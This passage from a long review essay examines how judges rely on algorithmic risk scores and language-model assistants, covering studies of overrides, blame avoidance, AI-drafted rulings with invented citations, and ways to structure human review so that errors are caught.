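To find out whether the overrides helped, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 18% of those released miss court or get arrested again. The researchers estimated what that percentage would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores instead. If the estimate is 16%, the judge did two percentage points worse than the algorithm. The release rates have to match because a stricter judge will see fewer missed court dates and new arrests just by releasing fewer people. The researchers could not observe how detained people would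 have behaved, so they estimated it from the results of judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores. This works because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than chance at choosing when to override it. About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm.

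The best judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and in similar cases, but they made better use of information that it lacked. The others gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to warnings noted by court staff, such as a threat to a victim. In a survey, the best judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the others attached more to demographic factors such as race. The two groups had similar years of experience, although the best judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

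These findings are compatible with the Wisconsin trial, where the judge did better than the tool, because a tool can rank people well by risk and still recommend jail for too many of them. In that trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's actual recommendations, which were stricter than the judge's decisions and so would have jailed more people who would have behaved well. Angelova and colleagues tested only how well the algorithm ranked people by risk, setting aside how strict its designers wanted to be.

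The city's results give people who oversee judges a reason not to treat overrides as proof of careful review. A judge there could override one recommendation in five, give reasons each time, and still make worse decisions than if they had followed every recommendation. The algorithm also had considerable influence on judges who overrode it this often. When a small difference in points changed the recommendation from release to detention, the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points.

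### Does the evidence rule out over-reliance?

Laboratory studies have also found modest effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, in which people predicted whether defendants would offend, saw an algorithm's advice, and then changed 7% of their predictions. If they had initially agreed with the algorithm in 70% of cases, as the Wisconsin judge did, and changed only predictions that it contradicted, they would have changed 23% of those predictions.

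Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence "does not suggest over-reliance". They think it should calm fears, notably among lawyers, that risk scores are causing automation bias. Their examples of work on that danger are Ruschemeier and Hondrich (2024), on automation bias in public administration, and Romeo and Conti (2025), a review of research on people working with AI.

There is reason to worry that judges will rely too heavily on risk scores. Leaving the final decision to a judge protects a defendant from a faulty score only if the judge can be expected to notice the fault. Pilots, engineering students and pathologists have followed wrong advice that they had the knowledge to reject, and it is not obvious that legal training prevents this. But the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising a study of judges who resisted a tool for predicting reoffending, objects that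 researchers tend to assume uncritical reliance without any empirical basis.

The reviewers are right on the narrow point that judges do not generally follow risk scores automatically. If they did, they would not have rejected half of the recommendations to detain. But none of the field studies counted how often judges accepted wrong advice in cases they would have decided correctly alone. The Wisconsin judge's increased agreement with the PSA must have corrected some errors and introduced others. Since the total number of errors barely changed, the two may have been about equal.

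Average effects can also hide complete deference by a few judges. Suppose a court has ten judges, each of whom would agree with a tool's recommendations 70% of the time without seeing them. After the court introduces the tool, one judge follows every recommendation and the other nine ignore them. Average agreement rises to 73% (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 70). That is a smaller rise than in Dane County, yet every defendant who comes before that one judge loses the benefit of human review. The large differences between judges in Kentucky and Virginia suggest that this could happen in practice.

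Some of the agreement between judges and risk scores may have nothing to do with trust in the tool. Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large criminal courts for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* and found that they used scores strategically to manage competing pressures from the institutions around them. If a judge cites a score to defend a decision she has already made, an auditor who sees only the recommendation and the order will count the decision as agreement with the tool.

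Judges may also have given cases little scrutiny even before they had risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors in setting bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a 2001 experiment by Dhami and Ayton, a rule using only two factors best described the bail decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. If judges already decide in a few minutes on one or two facts, a score merely replaces one shortcut with another. More scrutiny could be lost when a judge who normally reads sixty pages relies on a score.

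The type of tool also matters. The factors in a bail score are mostly ones that a judge can see for herself, and the score is wrong often enough to keep her wary. Manzey's students had watched their aid make 18 correct diagnoses in a row. The judge deciding evictions might go weeks without noticing an error in her software, so the evidence from bail hearings offers her little reassurance. That evidence comes overwhelmingly from the United States, and mostly from old-fashioned points systems. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one court or parole system that used more advanced machine learning to predict crime. They also say that their review was not exhaustive and that researchers need to track judges' overrides for longer.

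### A recommendation as a shield from blame

A judge might follow a recommendation because it protects her if the decision goes wrong, even if it gives her no new information. Albright tested this idea with about 131,000 Kentucky bail cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Before June 2011, court officers could already tell judges by telephone whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. A law that month added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, but did not change how risk was calculated. If recommendations work only by giving judges information, this one should have had no effect, because the judges already had the information.

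Albright's theory is that it changed the price of a mistake. Suppose a judge cares only about criticism. She will then require money bail when

*P*(m) × *c*(m) > *P*(d) × *c*(d)

Here *P*(m) is the chance that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again if the judge does not require money, and *c*(m) is the criticism the judge would face for it. *P*(d) is the chance that the defendant cannot pay and stays in jail, and *c*(d) is the criticism for that. Suppose the right-hand side is 0.5 and *c*(m) is 5. The judge will then require money from anyone whose risk is above 10%. If a recommendation to release halves *c*(m) to 2.5, the limit rises to 20%, and the judge becomes more lenient even though her view of how dangerous each defendant is has not changed.

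Decisions changed as this theory predicts. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the share released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. The share did not rise similarly among high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

However, the law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, which had been optional. Some of the change could therefore have come from judges hearing the level for the first time. To estimate how often judges had already been using it, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. The level made a difference of 7.9 points there before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other 20%, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone made lenient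 bail 30–40% more likely for defendants just below the high-risk boundary.

A second check used defendants whom any judge would recognise as low-risk, because they faced only minor charges and had no convictions, missed court dates or other risk factors. A judge learns almost nothing from being told that such a person is low-risk. Yet the share of this group given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

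This is strong evidence that a recommendation can change decisions apart from the information it gives. There is weaker evidence that it does so by shielding judges from blame, because Albright had no data on what judges feared or how anyone criticised them. The recommendation came from the state legislature, so some judges may have followed it out of respect for the law. Judges who overrode it also had to give a reason, and although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough, even a small effort can discourage people. In a summary on the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Albright describes the results more cautiously, as consistent with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions".

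Some anecdotal evidence supports the idea that recommendations shield judges from blame. Albright quotes a report that New York judges routinely said they released people only because the law forced them to. A recommendation can also expose officials to blame when they depart from it. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for his removal after his office requested low bail for a man who was released and went on to kill. Critics said, in part, that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

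Even if the Kentucky judges followed the recommendations only for protection from blame, that would not show that they felt less responsible for their decisions. The same is true of the Canadian judges and lawyers in the survey described earlier. There is also no evidence that the Kentucky judges looked less closely at their cases, since the court data do not record what they discussed on the telephone. Following the recommendation was not necessarily a mistake, either. The law required the lowest bail that would protect the public and bring the defendant back to court, which for someone with no record and a minor charge is presumably no money. If fear of criticism had been making judges too harsh, protection from blame would have improved their decisions.

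Albright's large effect is also compatible with the finding that incarceration in Kentucky hardly changed. Some defendants can pay money bail and go home, so a judge who stops requiring it from them becomes more lenient without reducing the number of people in jail.

### Fear of a release that goes wrong

Fear of blame may also lead judges to detain people even when a tool recommends release. If a released person commits a violent crime, the mistake is public and people can see which judge made it, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well.

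Kentucky's judges continued to require money bail in about half of the cases where the law recommended against it. They may have feared blame, or they may have disagreed with the legislature, which had recommended far more leniency than most judges thought wise.

Elections provide a better test, because they make criticism more damaging to judges at a known date. In many American states, voters choose the judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a 2024 study of bail judges in contested partisan elections, found that just before the vote, those seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. The algorithm's accuracy had not changed, so the judges were presumably responding to the voters.

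The same fear can make judges override an algorithm. In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues studied what judges did after handling the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The case gave them no information about the next defendant, yet the weaker judges became much more likely to detain people with low scores, whom the algorithm recommended releasing. They may have feared being blamed for a similar crime, or the shocking case may have made such crimes seem more likely.

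If fear of blame is the cause, it pushes judges towards detention whatever the tool recommends. They therefore seem to follow the tool when its recommendation is harsh and to think independently when it is lenient. A judge's override rate could rise or fall without any change in how much she trusts the algorithm or how carefully she reads.

Fear of blame cannot be the main influence on most bail decisions, though. Judges in Dane County and the mid-Atlantic city released about half of the people whom a tool had marked for cash bail or detention. These releases pose the greatest risk to a judge's reputation, because a critic could point to the warning she ignored.

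People tend to see decisions by algorithms as less fair than decisions by judges, but they may be more accepting when a judge consults an algorithm and keeps the final say. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this arrangement narrows the gap. In two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated bail, sentencing and arbitration decisions. If a human's final say is enough to reassure people, a court could gain public acceptance by having a judge sign the decision, without showing that she had examined anything.

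Public pressure does not seem to make judges use the tools better, either. In the election study, when judges followed more of the recommendations to detain, rates of missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed.

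## What judges do with language-model assistants

A judge who accepts a risk score still has to work out her own reasons for the decision. A language-model assistant can supply the reasons too, in a summary, a legal analysis or a complete draft order that she only has to sign if she agrees.

Checking those reasons can take as long as producing them. A judge can check within a minute whether a case cited in a draft exists, but she has to read it to learn whether it supports the point. If the draft leaves out a case that would have changed the result, she will probably find out only by repeating the research.

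Facts pose the same problem. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey of American judges, quotes one who had heard of an AI summary of a transcript that included an invented witness. Anyone who had read the transcript would have noticed, but people often ask for a summary because they have not read the document. Another judge described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI for one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake. The clerk was well placed to notice because she had just done the research herself, but that also meant she did not need the AI's memo.

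### What federal judges say they do

In December 2025 Jaitley and colleagues emailed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges, and 112 replied. More than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. They favoured tools built into legal databases such as Westlaw over general chatbots. The most common task was legal research (30.0%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%). Only two judges (1.8%) used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. Five said they used it to inform decisions, and two said they used it to make decisions.

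Fifteen judges said that they did not use AI in their work, though they had just reported using particular tools, and three of them had reported weekly use. Judges may know even less about their staff's use of AI than about their own. About 40% said that someone else in their chambers used AI for legal research, but a few did not know whether their staff used it at all. A third of the judges permitted staff to use AI, 20.4% formally prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it and 24.1% had no official policy.

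The true figures could be quite different. With 112 replies, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, and nearly four in five of the judges contacted did not answer. The survey also went out about six weeks after two federal judges admitted that their rulings had included material made up by AI. Several respondents mentioned such incidents, and these probably made it harder for judges to admit to drafting with AI, even in confidence.

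Many judges who allow AI insist that someone check its output. One tells clerks that they can lose their jobs for citing an invented case. Another would seriously consider resigning after publishing an opinion with invented citations. These judges do not sound as though using AI makes them feel less responsible, but what people say about responsibility in general may not match how they feel after working through dozens of files in a morning.

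The survey did not cover how long judges spend checking or how often they find mistakes. One judge doubted that checking work is as good as doing it. This judge already worried about missing "some nuance" when editing human staff's drafts, and thought AI multiplied the risk.

### A trial with half of Pakistan's trial judges

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, so its courts have good reason to want judges to work faster. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,559 trial judges who volunteered, about half of the country's total. The researchers built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes, and its answers cite the passages it finds.

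Researchers randomly assigned the judges to three groups. The largest group received JudgeGPT and six 90-minute classes on how to use it and check its answers. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. The table shows how much more the first two groups used JudgeGPT than the third, which had no access to it.

| Group | Judges | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
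|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and targeted training | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT and general course | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| General course only | 182 | – | – |

Mehmood and colleagues compared districts because court records give case totals by district, not by judge. Districts where more judges had received JudgeGPT and targeted training in March 2024 resolved more cases that year. In the median district, where about 20% of judges had received both, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%.

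This effect is surprisingly large given how little the judges used the tool. If one judge in five produced the whole gain, those judges must have resolved about 31% more cases (6.3 ÷ 0.20). Yet judges with targeted training sent only about five prompts a week over the first 40 weeks, while the average judge decides about 27 cases a week. One prompt for every five cases seems too little to make a judge nearly a third more productive, unless the prompts went to the most time-consuming cases or colleagues benefited too.

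The comparison is also weaker than one would expect from three randomised groups. The court records end in 2024, and the two smaller groups did not start their courses until February 2025, so they do not contribute to the 6.3% figure. The order in which volunteers received the tool was random, but the number of judges who volunteered in each district was not. Still, the gain remained when the researchers left out any one region, and they rarely got an effect as large when they reshuffled the assignments at random. Some gain seems likely, though its size is doubtful.

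Mehmood and colleagues found no sign that the extra speed made rulings worse. When the share of trained judges rose by 20 percentage points, appeals fell by about 0.15 per 1,000 resolved cases. That is less than 1% of the usual rate, and the fall is not statistically significant after the strictest corrections. It will take years to learn whether higher courts overturn more of these rulings.

The researchers also had a GPT model compare opinions that the same judge had written before and after the training. It chose the later opinion as better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and in 42% for judges without the tool. Two Pakistani lawyers who did not know which opinion was which agreed with the model 71% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other, so the scores probably reflect what lawyers consider a good opinion. But a clear, well-organised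 ruling can still be wrong. For example, an opinion that clearly explained why a tenant had received notice would score well even if the notice had been returned unopened.

The trial did not measure whether rulings were correct, how responsible the judges felt or how closely they examined the evidence, though its figures on working time are relevant to the last of these. Judges reported spending an average of 16.2 hours a week on legal research and writing judgments, or about 37 minutes for each case decided. Those with JudgeGPT reported no significant change in research time. If they really decided 31% more cases in the same hours, the average fell to about 28 minutes. The nine-minute difference may be typing that JudgeGPT saved them or time they no longer spent reading and thinking.

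Nearly 60% of the judges' recorded prompts to JudgeGPT requested information, such as an explanation of a law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have already reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge asked JudgeGPT to do the substantive work, for example by asking which decision was right or requesting an order with little guidance. Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges did not use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. That fairly describes most prompts, but if trained judges delegated at the average rate, each of them asked JudgeGPT to do the core of the job about once a week.

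Targeted training led judges to use the assistants more for improving text and summarising, and less for open-ended legal questions, where false answers are more likely and harder to detect. A judge can easily check changes to her own text because she knows what she meant to write. She can easily check a summary only if she has read the original, so the shift towards summarising may have improved safety less than it appears.

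### Four minutes a file in Los Angeles

When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the court can rule for the plaintiff by default. Nobody argues the other side, so the defendant depends on the court to notice faults in the claim. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studies this check at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, where only 6% of defendants in debt collection cases respond. The court reviews up to 30,000 requests for default judgment in these cases each year. Its staff attorneys spend about four minutes on each request, and the average file has 55 pages, so the hypothetical eviction judge's workload is realistic.

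The researchers first measured how well the court did without AI. Specially trained law students re-examined 188 cases in which it had granted default judgment to companies that buy debts. In 4% of the cases, a major defect, such as a claim that was too old, should have prevented judgment. In 10% the court should have reduced the amount, and 32% contained errors that the plaintiff should have corrected before judgment. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none for failing the requirements studied, although six had major defects that should have prevented judgment.

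The true catch rate is clearly low, though six misses are too few to show that it is zero. A court that caught 40% of such defects would still miss six in a row about 5% of the time (0.6⁶ = 0.047). The court had no machine to overrate or share the blame with, so haste alone can apparently reduce a review to little more than a signature.

Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant that checks each file against seven legal requirements, recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each, and cites the passages it relied on. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review files with or without it. The students had 80 minutes of training and up to ten minutes per file. The table combines published figures with values calculated from them.

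| | Students alone | Students with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements judged correctly | 88% | 94% |
| Average time per requirement | 49 seconds | 37 seconds |
| Caught defects that should prevent judgment | 8 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Caught claims for too much money | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Accepted files without a defect that should prevent judgment | 82% | 91% |

With the assistant, students' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and their review time fell by 25.9%. The assistant saved the most time when students had to search many pages for one fact, such as the date of the last payment. It saved less time on tracing who had owned the debt, which takes more reasoning, and that saving could be due to chance. This fits the idea that an assistant helps most when checking its answer takes less time than finding the answer without it.

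Students took about 4.3 minutes for the seven requirements with the assistant, down from 5.8 without it. That is close to what court staff already spend, so the assistant might make a careful review possible in the time the court has. But the experiment does not show what happens under a four-minute limit. Students in a hurry might accept more of the assistant's mistakes, or the assistant might help more because unaided students would run out of time.

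Much of the gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms. Unaided students wrongly rejected 18% of the files that had no disqualifying defect, and the assistant halved that rate. But the court's problem is that it rejects almost nothing. Unaided students caught eight of the 11 disqualifying defects, and students with the assistant caught one more, while the court had caught none of six. The students had more time than the court, used a checklist and knew that researchers would mark their answers, so time and a checklist may matter more than the AI for catching the most serious defects.

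The assistant alone judged about 93% of requirements correctly, compared with 94% for students using it, and the difference could be due to chance. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly, which is evidence of over-reliance. The published accuracy rates imply that the assistant made about 104 mistakes in 1,428 recommendations and that students using it made about 90. If they accepted fewer than half of the assistant's mistakes (52), at least 38 of their 90 came from rejecting correct advice. As in the hypothetical court described earlier, people corrected many of the machine's errors but made new ones that offset most of those corrections.

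These were law students new to the task. Experienced staff might spot more mistakes, or they might have grown used to approving everything.

### Two rulings that litigants had to correct

In 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained invented material. On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. The state's lawyers pointed out that his order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties, misquoted the law and mentioned four people who do not appear in the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. A ruling by Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey included invented quotations from other cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025).

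Both judges attributed the use of AI to their staff. In a letter answering questions from Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the committee, Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the case record. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT. In a passage quoted by FedScoop, he added that the intern had done so "without authorization, without disclosure" and against his chambers' policy.

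Wingate's chambers normally put a draft through several levels of review, including tools that check citations. TribLive reports that both judges said these rulings had gone out without their usual review. The ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* says the judges withdrew the rulings after litigants pointed out the errors.

The judges' accounts suggest that they were relying on their staff rather than showing automation bias themselves. A judge whose intern hides the use of ChatGPT, for example, cannot be overrating it. The clerk and the intern may have trusted the tools too much, or they may have expected someone further along to catch any mistakes. In that case, the people in chambers were sharing responsibility with one another as well as with a machine. The judges' letters are not enough to settle this, because each judge was explaining an embarrassing failure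 to a senator who was investigating it.

Neals described the release of the draft as "human error". Grassley did not accept blaming staff as an excuse. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, he says one judge blamed an intern and the other a clerk, and compares them to a lawyer who blames a paralegal for a bad brief. In Liu and Li's experiment, readers held a human reviewer less responsible when AI had done more of the work. Grassley made no such allowance, though a senator overseeing the courts has reasons to be stricter than an ordinary reader. Both judges have tightened their procedures, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, and Neals has banned his clerks and interns from drafting with AI.

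Known cases like these probably understate the problem, because they came to light when an opposing party had a reason to read the ruling closely. One judge in Jaitley's survey, who has had between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at a time, expected to miss invented citations in lawyers' briefs unless the other side pointed them out. In a default judgment the other side is absent, so an invented fact in the order might never be noticed. Invented people and quotations are also unusually easy to prove false. If a draft misstates what a real case decided, the losing party may think the judge read the case differently.

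### Do models follow the law better than judges?

The value of a judge's check depends partly on whether she or the model is more likely to get the law right. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that other researchers had given to 31 federal judges and a group of law students. A general had appealed against his conviction for helping an army that committed war crimes. The versions of the case differed in whether an earlier decision supported upholding or overturning the conviction, and in whether the general was remorseful or openly contemptuous of the court. His attitude should not have affected the legal question.

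| Share upholding the conviction | Precedent supports conviction | Precedent supports overturning it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | 65% | 86% |
| Law students | 92% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 76% |

GPT-4o's decisions shifted towards the precedent, as the students' did, while the judges' shifted away from it. But GPT-4o still upheld the conviction in about three-quarters of the runs where the precedent favoured overturning it. Posner and Saran suggest that the model may be biased towards affirming lower courts. None of the precedents was binding, so a judge could lawfully have disagreed with them.

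The general's character had a large effect on the judges. When the precedent supported conviction, they upheld the conviction of every contemptuous defendant but only 40% of the remorseful ones. None of them mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, and three of the 31 gave reasons that supported the opposite of their decision. Someone overseeing a judge therefore can't assume that her reasons reveal what influenced her, even when she wrote them herself.

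Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges by telling it that real judges take sympathy into account. It still did not favour the sympathetic defendant, but precedent no longer affected its decisions. A clerk who adds an instruction to a prompt could likewise change the legal analysis unintentionally.

Newer models did much better on a more ordinary case. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) used an experiment in which 61 federal judges had decided which state's law applied to a car accident. The injured passenger had losses of $750,000. She could recover all of it under Nebraska law, but only $250,000 under Kansas law as the experiment presented it. Some judges had to follow Wyoming's fixed rule, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had to follow South Dakota's looser standard, which applies the law of the state with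 the closest relationship to the dispute. The experimenters took this to be the state where both people had lived.

By the experimenters' definition, the judges followed the law 52% of the time. GPT-5 followed it in all 200 runs, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro also followed it every time. GPT-4.1 followed it only 50% of the time, because it always got the standard right and the rule wrong. The Los Angeles assistant uses GPT-4.1, which did well there at finding facts in a file and comparing them with a list of requirements, so a model's success at one kind of legal work is evidently weak evidence of how it will do at another.

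Posner and Saran doubt that all the judges' departures were mistakes. South Dakota's standard leaves room for judgment, and some judges gave plausible reasons for choosing the place of the accident. Averaged over the four versions of the case in each state, judges followed Wyoming's rule about 77% of the time and South Dakota's standard about 45%. Some may also have wanted a badly injured woman to be fully compensated. Overall, 69% chose Nebraska law, which was the correct answer for only 54% of them. The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks, so they might do better in a real case.

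Both experiments supplied the relevant facts and legal materials in advance. They tested whether a model can apply the law to established facts, which is only part of a judge's work. In the eviction file, a model that states the notice rules perfectly will still get the case wrong if it misses the returned envelope.

The judges and the models also worked separately, so these results do not show what a judge would do with a model's draft in front of her. If she overrode GPT-5 as often as these judges departed from the fixed rule, she would make its decisions less faithful to the law, though she might consider some of them fairer. An auditor who counted every such override as an error would be assuming that a judge should never bend a rule to avoid an unjust result, which lawyers have debated for generations.

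## How to set up a judge's review so that errors are caught

The Los Angeles study of default judgments suggests that how a court organises a review may matter as much as which assistant it buys. The seven steps below are written for a court like the eviction judge's. The evidence for them comes mostly from students and online volunteers, and each experiment tested only one or two of the steps. A court that adopts all seven should therefore treat them as an experiment and measure the results.

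### Step 1: Choose tasks that are quicker to check than to do

A judge is more likely to check an assistant's answer if checking takes little effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats people as weighing the effort of thinking against what they expect to gain from it. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, summarises five studies with 731 participants that fit this view. In these studies, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the problem unaided.

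A court can apply this by timing the work. If finding the date of a tenant's last payment takes five minutes and checking the page the assistant cites takes 30 seconds, the assistant saves four and a half minutes even if the judge checks every time. But a summary of a whole file saves her time only if she doesn't check it.

In eviction cases, the assistant could add up the arrears and count the days in the notice period, citing the page for each figure. It can also look for unusual circumstances, but the software failed at this task in the case of the tenant with dementia. The judge should therefore read the file too and decide whether it contains anything unusual, because there is no other way to check the assistant's answer.

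A large time saving is a bad sign when the work is slow to check. If judges who receive summaries start finishing their files in half the time, they have probably stopped reading the originals.

### Step 2: Decide when the judge sees the advice

A judge who reads the file before the advice may notice problems the advice would have led her to overlook, but she gives up much of the time the assistant could save. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) compared the two orders using mock criminal cases. In the study, 150 people in Spain judged three cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed to guilt or all pointed to innocence. A supposed AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. About half the participants gave their verdict before seeing the AI's rating,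 and the rest gave it afterwards.

| | Verdict before seeing the AI's rating | Verdict after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Correct in both cases where the AI was right | 35.1% | 63.2% |

Judging first protected people only until they saw the AI's wrong rating. When they then had to confirm or change it, the share with the correct answer fell from 66.2% to 43.2%. At the same step, 34.2% of the group that saw the rating first were correct. The nine-point gap has a margin of error of about 16 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Of the 74 people who had judged first, only 10 ended up with the AI's wrong answer, while 32 settled on "medium". The wrong advice seems to have made people unsure more often than it convinced them.

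The people who got 35.1% in the bottom row of the table had not yet seen the correct advice, so the row shows how much good advice helped. It doesn't measure any harm from judging first.

A second experiment, with 260 people, used clearer evidence. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI wrongly indicated guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's rating put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for people who saw the rating first. The wrong advice had some effect, but both averages were still well below 50.

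An experiment by Green and Chen, described by Agudo and colleagues, gives better support for judging first. People estimated how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested before trial. Those who made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's, and could then revise it, were more accurate than those who saw the algorithm's estimate first or never saw it.

Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions, because they force people to think before accepting advice. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they come from fields such as medicine and aviation, where staff might have to consider an alternative diagnosis before accepting one. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing designs on 199 people and found less over-reliance than with simple explanations.

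Forcing has drawbacks, though. Buçinca and colleagues found that it helped people who like effortful thinking more than people who don't. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* reports that it also made people follow correct advice less often, and that the designs that worked best were often the most frustrating to use. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of work close to a judge's, in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence and three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

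On balance, the judge should record a provisional answer before she sees the assistant's, at least on questions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as whether the tenant received notice. She should note the page she relied on and, if she later changes her answer, name the document that led her to change it. Agudo's participants did not have to do this, so it is unproven, but it addresses the point where they lost their advantage.

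An arrangement that takes less work is for the assistant to show the judge the relevant documents but withhold its verdict. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) describes forcing designs of this kind, but argues that the material they provide still explains only the machine's decision. In the eviction file, an assistant that has mistaken proof of posting for proof of delivery would probably show the posting receipt and leave out the returned envelope.

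The court can tell from its logs whether the provisional answer has become a formality. A judge who enters it before opening any documents is guessing, and one who abandons it whenever the assistant disagrees gains nothing from answering before seeing the advice.

### Step 3: Make the answer easy to check

The assistant could display only a verdict, a verdict with reasons, the passages it relied on, or a confidence estimate. Reasons alone are a poor safeguard against errors. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which explanations made people more willing to accept recommendations, even wrong ones.

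Breaking an AI's assessment into parts may not help either. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked 93 people, mostly students, to use an AI dashboard to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise that person's degree. Some participants saw a single score for each applicant, and others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. The two groups opened about the same amount of the underlying information and chose about equally well.

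Material that exposes an error seems to work better. In one experiment cited in *AI Watchdog*, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and less still when they saw all of it. In another, people found it easier to verify a data analysis when the AI divided it into steps and assumptions that they could edit. For each legal requirement, the assistant should therefore link to the original page, so the judge can see with one click whether page 12 proves delivery or only posting. If she doesn't open the link, the citation may just make her more trusting.

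The assistant can also argue both sides. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered difficult two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could discuss each question with an OpenAI model, which they knew was usually but not always right. Half of them first read a model's arguments for each answer.

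People who had read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when the model was wrong. But they were not significantly more accurate overall than the others (73% compared with 69%; the model alone got 75%), and their stated confidence was a slightly worse guide to whether they were right.

The result is modest, but having an assistant argue both sides has another advantage when the tenant does not appear. Nobody else will argue her case, and the assistant's best argument for her may raise a point that the judge would otherwise not hear.

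Looking for confirmation outside the file is riskier. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

Language models tend to be overconfident, so a percentage showing how certain the model is would be of little use to the judge. "No proof of delivery found" is more useful because she can look for the proof. Kupfer and colleagues also cite evidence that giving information a dominant position on the screen affects automation bias, which is a reason not to put "legal requirements met" at the top.

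If this step is failing, judges will open the assistant's summary but not the linked pages, or they will miss test citations that do not support the point.

### Step 4: Make the judge answerable for how she checks

Judges already know that they are responsible for their orders, so telling them again may achieve little. What a person has to answer for seems to matter. According to Kupfer and colleagues' summary of flight simulations by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), people who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions checked the automation more and showed less automation bias. Kupfer and colleagues also cite research in which people performed better when they were responsible for how they reached a decision, but not when they were responsible for the outcome.

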